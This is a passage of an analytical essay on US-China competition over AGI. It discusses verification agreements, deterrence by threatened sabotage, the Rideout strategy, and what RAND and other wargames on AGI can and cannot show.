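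For AI, the article considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of computing and let the other side monitor it. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and special hardware could confirm how a chip has been used without revealing the training method. But solving one problem can worsen another. For example, better AI analysis of data-centre records would detect more hidden training runs, but it would also let inspectors infer more about a rival's secret methods. The inspected state would then have a reason to release less data, leaving the other side less certain again.

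The article also argues that a state might accept monitoring if it expects any lead to be temporary, because early warning protects both sides. But if a large lead becomes permanent, warning mainly helps the laggard, and the leader has no incentive to take part. In Sytsma's terms, verification is easiest to agree on when λx is negative, because the lead would fade anyway, and harder when λx is positive, because the leader has less reason to sign even though the follower needs the agreement far more.

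American policy proposals don't always address this tension. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues advise the United States to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. They also recommend extending its AI lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations. Doing both could be sensible, since a strong position can persuade a rival to negotiate. But if the lead grew large enough to look permanent, the United States would have less interest in the agreements that the verification technology was meant to support.

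### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states could restrain each other without an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutually assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, so none would make one. They regard this as the default condition because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres.

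In Root's first game the states carry out sabotage, and both are worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat alone will be enough. Their states can watch first and respond only to a dangerous project, whereas the players in Root's one-shot game must choose without seeing what the other does. Deterrence therefore requires states to see what their rivals are doing, as an agreement does. If a state can't distinguish a rival's bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial data centre, it may attack too early or too late. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend stabilising measures such as making AI projects more transparent and agreeing on how escalation would proceed. They also want data centres built away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

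In the two-economy model, denial would change the coefficients, whereas sabotage, such as an attack on a data centre, would reduce the existing technology gap without changing them. If an attack halves the log technology gap and technology then grows only through self-reinforcement, the leader regains its original lead in 6.9 years with λx at 0.10, but in 1.4 years with λx at 0.50. At the higher value, a follower would have to attack repeatedly and would risk war each time.

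In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr objects that the threat to attack a rival's project isn't credible. In an invented example, a state expects to lose 100 if its rival achieves dominance, and thinks the rival's project has a 20 per cent chance of achieving it. Bombing the data centres has a 30 per cent chance of starting a war in which the state would also lose 100. It should not attack, because the expected loss is 30 from the risk of war and only 20 from the project. It would be willing to attack if it thought the project had more than a 30 per cent chance of success, but by then the rival might have copied the finished model to other sites. The threat of a covert cyberattack is more credible because such an attack is less likely to start a war, but it may delay the rival by only weeks or months.

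This objection is strongest for open attacks on a nuclear power. It is weaker if leaders are convinced that losing the race would end their state, since they might then accept very high risks. Mazarr instead proposes mutual restraint, resilience and assurance (steps that persuade a rival it doesn't face domination). That approach still has to overcome the verification problems above.

### The Rideout strategy

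Frelinger and Mueller also want to avoid a war over AI. Under their Rideout strategy, the United States would make its own AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. An adversary would then have less to gain from aggression, and American leaders would have more options whatever form advanced AI took. The strategy does not rely on threats against a rival's AI projects or on agreements to slow them down.

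In a RAND podcast (2026), the speakers compare the transition to AGI with shooting rapids rather than rowing in a regatta, because surviving matters as much as speed and governments have only limited control over how the transition unfolds. They also criticise the idea that crossing a single AGI threshold decides the race. They expect AI to develop unevenly across fields, so the transition could last much longer than that idea implies.

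The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s American planners feared that a surprise attack could disarm them, so any crisis put them under pressure to act at once. By the late 1960s both superpowers had a second-strike capability, so their leaders did not have to act immediately. Frelinger describes time as an asset that the strategy would let governments use well.

One weakness of the analogy is that a missile that survives an attack threatens the attacker only with retaliation, whereas a surviving data centre continues to improve its owner's AI. If China believes that American AGI would bring the United States lasting dominance, a more resilient American AI industry makes that outcome harder to prevent. Rideout therefore weakens deterrence by sabotage, which works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. This problem matters much less if Frelinger and Mueller are right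 that no single threshold decides the race, because neither state would have a strong reason to attack the other's data centres.

Whether a state benefits from waiting also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. Sytsma warns that waiting for certainty is itself risky for a follower, because a growing gap becomes harder to reverse. The United States can be patient if its lead is stable or widening, but a Chinese government that feared a self-reinforcing American lead would find it much harder to wait.

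## What players did in the AGI games

In the models of denial and sabotage, the researcher decides what each government wants. In Root's model, states sabotage each other because the payoffs he set make sabotage the better choice. In a game, human players judge what their government wants and whether sabotage serves it. The designers still decide what has happened in the world, which roles exist and often how fast AI advances, so we have to separate their decisions from the players' before we can treat a game as evidence.

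### Races between governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is an early and well-known game about an AI race. Players typically form four teams representing governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each round the teams negotiate, develop technologies and take actions, sometimes secretly, and a game master describes the consequences. In 2024 the developers published an account based on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years.

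According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers found that technology companies generally ended up racing. The companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers have become more concerned about this over time. They also found that espionage and cyberwarfare were widespread, that teams struggled to cooperate, and that the races often had several winners.

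The teams raced in large part because the designers wanted to explore race-like conditions and cast them as rivals, so their racing is weak evidence about real companies. They also promised safety and then neglected it, which is more informative, at least if no rule pushed them towards it. The number of winners is harder to interpret because it depends on how quickly a trailing team can catch up under the game's rules.

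Other groups have since run similar games. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, holds tabletop exercises in which players represent governments and AI companies. In one version, the organisers specify that China's leaders are competent and refuse to accept either human extinction or American dominance through AI. The game can therefore show what a government with those aims might achieve, but not what Chinese leaders actually want. After one exercise, a participant thought China could have done better by pressing for a deal earlier.

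### Absorbing AGI and attacking a rival's programme

RAND built the game Tsunami to study how AGI would affect relations between states. In the game, national leaders have to develop AGI and integrate it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches humans in most, if not all, domains, which is a looser definition than Sytsma's.

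Tsunami's main addition to the economic models is that government decisions affect absorption. In Sytsma's equations, better technology widens the use of AI at a fixed rate, ρ. In a game, a government can slow adoption to protect jobs or speed it up because a rival has done so, and the rate can change with each decision.

RAND draws lessons from Tsunami about how nations might behave and about how to design such games. The design lessons probably have firmer support, because designers can see whether a rule confuses players, while the lessons about nations depend on players making choices similar to those a government would make.

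Breakwater is a game about the danger that one country will attack another's AI programme. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the game and early plays of it. The researchers want to learn when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

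The designers chose preventive attack as the subject, so players probably think about it more than officials normally would. The number of attacks in the game is therefore a poor guide to how often real governments would attack. Comparing decisions within the game would be more useful. If players with the same options attacked when they expected AGI within a year but waited when they expected it in ten years, this would be some evidence that beliefs about timing affect the risk of attack. RAND presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses, and early plays cannot support much more.

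### The "Day After AGI" format

RAND's largest series uses a shorter format. Players act as senior American officials, usually members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting, where the players discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared. In the second turn, they receive news that changes or worsens the crisis.

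The designers write AI progress into the scenario. Players don't compete for points, and the games don't keep a score of national power. Nobody plays China in Two Moonshots, so China can't respond to what the Americans decide.

By October 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the programme. Each game lasts two hours, so the average game had about 13 players. Some scenarios have been run only a few times. For example, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of Robot Insurgency.

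| Scenario | Games | What the designers imposed | What players concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A Chinese crash programme to build AGI, then an American company's claim to have built it | The government must be able to check such claims; players differed on how aggressively to respond |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | A Chinese campaign that exploits American anger about AI, then physical attacks on AI infrastructure | Existing responses may be too weak, and finding the culprit takes too long |
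| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | Economic disruption caused by AI | Safety nets and taxes may not cope; there is no easy answer on how fast to adopt AI |

### How Two Moonshots builds in a race

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

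Predd and colleagues report that players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies. Some suggested giving the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI brought a lasting first-mover advantage. They disagreed about whether it would, and this affected which responses they took seriously.

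Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Others worried more about the danger to humanity and were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

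The designers left open how valuable moving first would be, but in their scenario AGI is a threshold that one side crosses before the other, and China's target date is a year away. That naturally raises the question of what happens if China crosses first, which players debated. Players would have had a different discussion if American AI had been better at research and Chinese AI better at running factories, because neither country would have been first in everything.

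The game also ends before anyone can see whether the lead lasts. Rivals never copy the American system during play, so players have to rely on their own guesses about how fast it would spread. Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of that guess. Suppose a measure raises the chance that America is first by 20 percentage points, but adds a 5 per cent chance of a crisis that would do 100 units of harm. Being first initially brings benefits at a rate of 10 units a year, and this rate halves over each half-life of the lead.

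| Player's belief about the lead | Total value of being first | Expected gain from the measure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It halves every year | 14 | 2.9 | 5 |
| It halves every five years | 72 | 14.4 | 5 |

The two players disagree only about the speed of imitation, yet the first should reject the measure and the second should support it. The break-even half-life is about 21 months. Players in a longer game would learn to reject the measure if the designers let China catch up within a year, and to support it if China never caught up.

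Perry World House, which doubts that AGI would bring easy victories in war, expects beliefs to have the same effect on real governments. Policymakers who shared its doubts would have less reason to keep AGI projects secret or rush them.

The six games suggest, but don't prove, that players' beliefs about AGI caused their choices. Players brought their own beliefs, and someone who already favoured a tough policy towards China might also be readier to believe that AGI gives a lasting lead. To test whether the beliefs affect the choices, the designers could tell half the groups that experts expect a lead to fade within months and the other half that experts expect it to last for decades. With six groups, even a perfect result would be only moderately strong evidence, because if three groups were going to choose the aggressive option anyway, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those were the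 three told the lead would last.

The Chinese timetable is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger cost $6.4 billion, so $200 billion would pay for about 31 like it. Together they would need the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, nearly three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China might buy or smuggle foreign chips, or spend much of the money on something else, but a player would still have had good reason to doubt that it could reach AGI in 12 months. Predd and colleagues found that players recognised the need to judge such claims. A player who accepted the date would have had little use for a power station that took three years to build.

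### Fast adoption and stability at home

The economic games are about how a country's own use of AGI could affect it. *Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), by Shenk, Girven, Sytsma and colleagues, describes them. RAND ran the 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026, usually with 10 to 16 players. Former officials played alongside people from business, civil society, think tanks and AI policy, some of them from Europe or Asia.

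In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs much faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. The designers had chosen economic disruption as the subject, so these warnings are not independent evidence that mass unemployment is coming. But the players themselves judged that existing programmes would be too slow, and people who have worked in government are well placed to judge that.

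Shenk and colleagues report that players also saw a conflict between economic strength and domestic order, and found no easy way to resolve it. If the United States adopted AI quickly to keep up with China, it could become less stable at home, but if it slowed down, it could lose economic and geopolitical ground.

An invented example shows why discussion alone can't settle this. Suppose a country's income grows by 5 per cent a year with fast adoption and 3 per cent with slow adoption, but fast adoption risks unrest, and each outbreak stops growth for three years. If the chance of an outbreak is 10 per cent a year, growth under fast adoption still averages about 3.8 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, it averages 2.6 per cent, which is less than under slow adoption. The two policies break even at about 22 per cent. Players can point out the risk of unrest, but they can't measure it in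 two hours, and nobody else knows the figure either.

Players expected taxes to be another weak point, because income tax revenue would fall as machines replaced workers, while demand for public spending would rise. This matters for national power because tax revenue limits what a government can spend. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages taxed at 25 per cent and 40 to profits taxed at 15 per cent. The government collects 21. If AGI raises output to 130 but the share of wages falls to 30 per cent, revenue from wages falls by about a third. Total revenue still rises to 23, because profits more than double. But if companies shift a quarter of those profits abroad, revenue drops to 20, which is less than the government collected before AGI, even though output is 30 per cent higher. Shenk and colleagues recommend international coordination on AI taxes and trade measures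 to prevent companies from shifting profits in this way.

Many players also feared that a few companies could gain enough power to resist oversight and influence politics. The paper recommends that governments test advanced AI systems themselves instead of relying on the companies' reports. It also recommends that they monitor the labour market in real time and that legislators approve emergency funds in advance, to be released once job losses pass a set level.

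*Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) describes seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploits this kind of unrest. China uses grievances about lost jobs and AI safety to stir up Americans, then escalates to physical attacks. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond. They also saw that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

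Arnold and colleagues report that players thought the Chinese messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This explanation is plausible, but the games don't test it, because the players were officials and the public's reaction was scripted. The games provide better evidence that identifying the attacker is difficult, because players experienced that themselves, although the designers controlled how much information they received.

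If the players are right, a country that uses AI widely gives its rival another target. In the Societal Warfare games, a follower without the best AI can still slow the leader down by making the leader's citizens less willing to accept the technology. In Sytsma's study, the leader gains from every increase in deployment, and public anger does not reduce those gains.

### Small numbers, absent leaders and no real stakes

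The number of games limits what they can show about how often something would happen. Even if players never choose a military attack in any run of a scenario, attacks could still be fairly common. The following table gives the highest frequency compatible with seeing no attacks, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Games without an attack | Attacks could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% of games |
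| 6 | 39% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 43 | 7% |

The calculation treats every game as independent, but games with the same script and facilitators aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even a precise figure would describe how these kinds of players behave in this scenario, and governments may behave differently.

Few players have held the offices they play. The Societal Warfare players included law students and RAND researchers as well as former federal officials. In one five-player game of Intelligence Rising, a single person played China. He had more experience with the game than the others and put large resources into secret moves, so China's conduct may have had more to do with his skill than with China itself.

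The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a crisis game about Taiwan in which a team of Americans played China against two versions of the US National Security Council, one led by people and one by AI. The China team backed down against the human council, but against the AI council it decided to attack Kinmen and Matsu, small islands held by Taiwan, to prepare for an invasion. The institute thinks the AI encouraged the attack by signaling that it wanted to avoid confrontation. But it acknowledges possible mirror imaging, in which people assume that an opponent thinks as they do. Chinese officials might have read the AI's signals differently than the American players did.

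Facilitators and notetakers also affect the outcome. When one team steals another's AI model, a game master may have to decide whether the theft closes the gap completely, partly or not at all. That decision plays the same role as the imitation rate in Sytsma's model, but the game master doesn't have to write it down or apply it consistently. In the Day After games, the person playing the National Security Advisor can spend half an hour on one option and two minutes on another. In the economic games, notetakers used a standard template, and RAND then summarised the notes with an internal AI tool before people reviewed the result. This process is good at finding what many groups said, but it can easily lose an unusual objection that only one player raised.

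Players also don't face the real consequences of their decisions. Ordering a cyberattack in a game won't bring retaliation, lose them an election or cause casualties they have to live with. This could make them bolder than real leaders, although players who want to look responsible in front of colleagues might be more cautious.

### Why the designers still use people

Software could run far more games. *Snow Globe* (2025), published by the CIA, describes a system that uses language models to run open-ended wargames. Earlier automated games mostly limited players to a fixed set of actions, but Snow Globe can respond to any move and introduce unexpected events. A thousand runs would remove most of the statistical uncertainty about how the language model plays, but that helps only if the model plays as leaders would.

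Past experience gives reason to doubt this. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) cites research on early American efforts to replace human players with computer models. Play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons. In the Taiwan game, by contrast, the AI council seemed less aggressive than the human one. Replacing people can evidently make play more or less aggressive, so a study of how governments might use AGI has good reason to include human judgement.

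Girven says the aim of RAND's games is "not prediction but preparedness". He wants them to show which decisions, powers and plans a government would need, and to expose blind spots before a real crisis. This is convincing because finding a gap takes far less evidence than estimating a probability. If former officials in a game respond to a company's claim to have built AGI and discover that no agency could check it, that one game is enough to reveal the problem, and six more would add little. An agency that could check such claims would be useful whether the first one was true or false.

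Girven also calls the games a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. They could become one if designers varied one assumption at a time, such as how long a lead lasts, and recruited more people who know how Chinese leaders make decisions. For now, the games are better evidence of what American officials would need to know in a crisis than of what the American or Chinese government would do.
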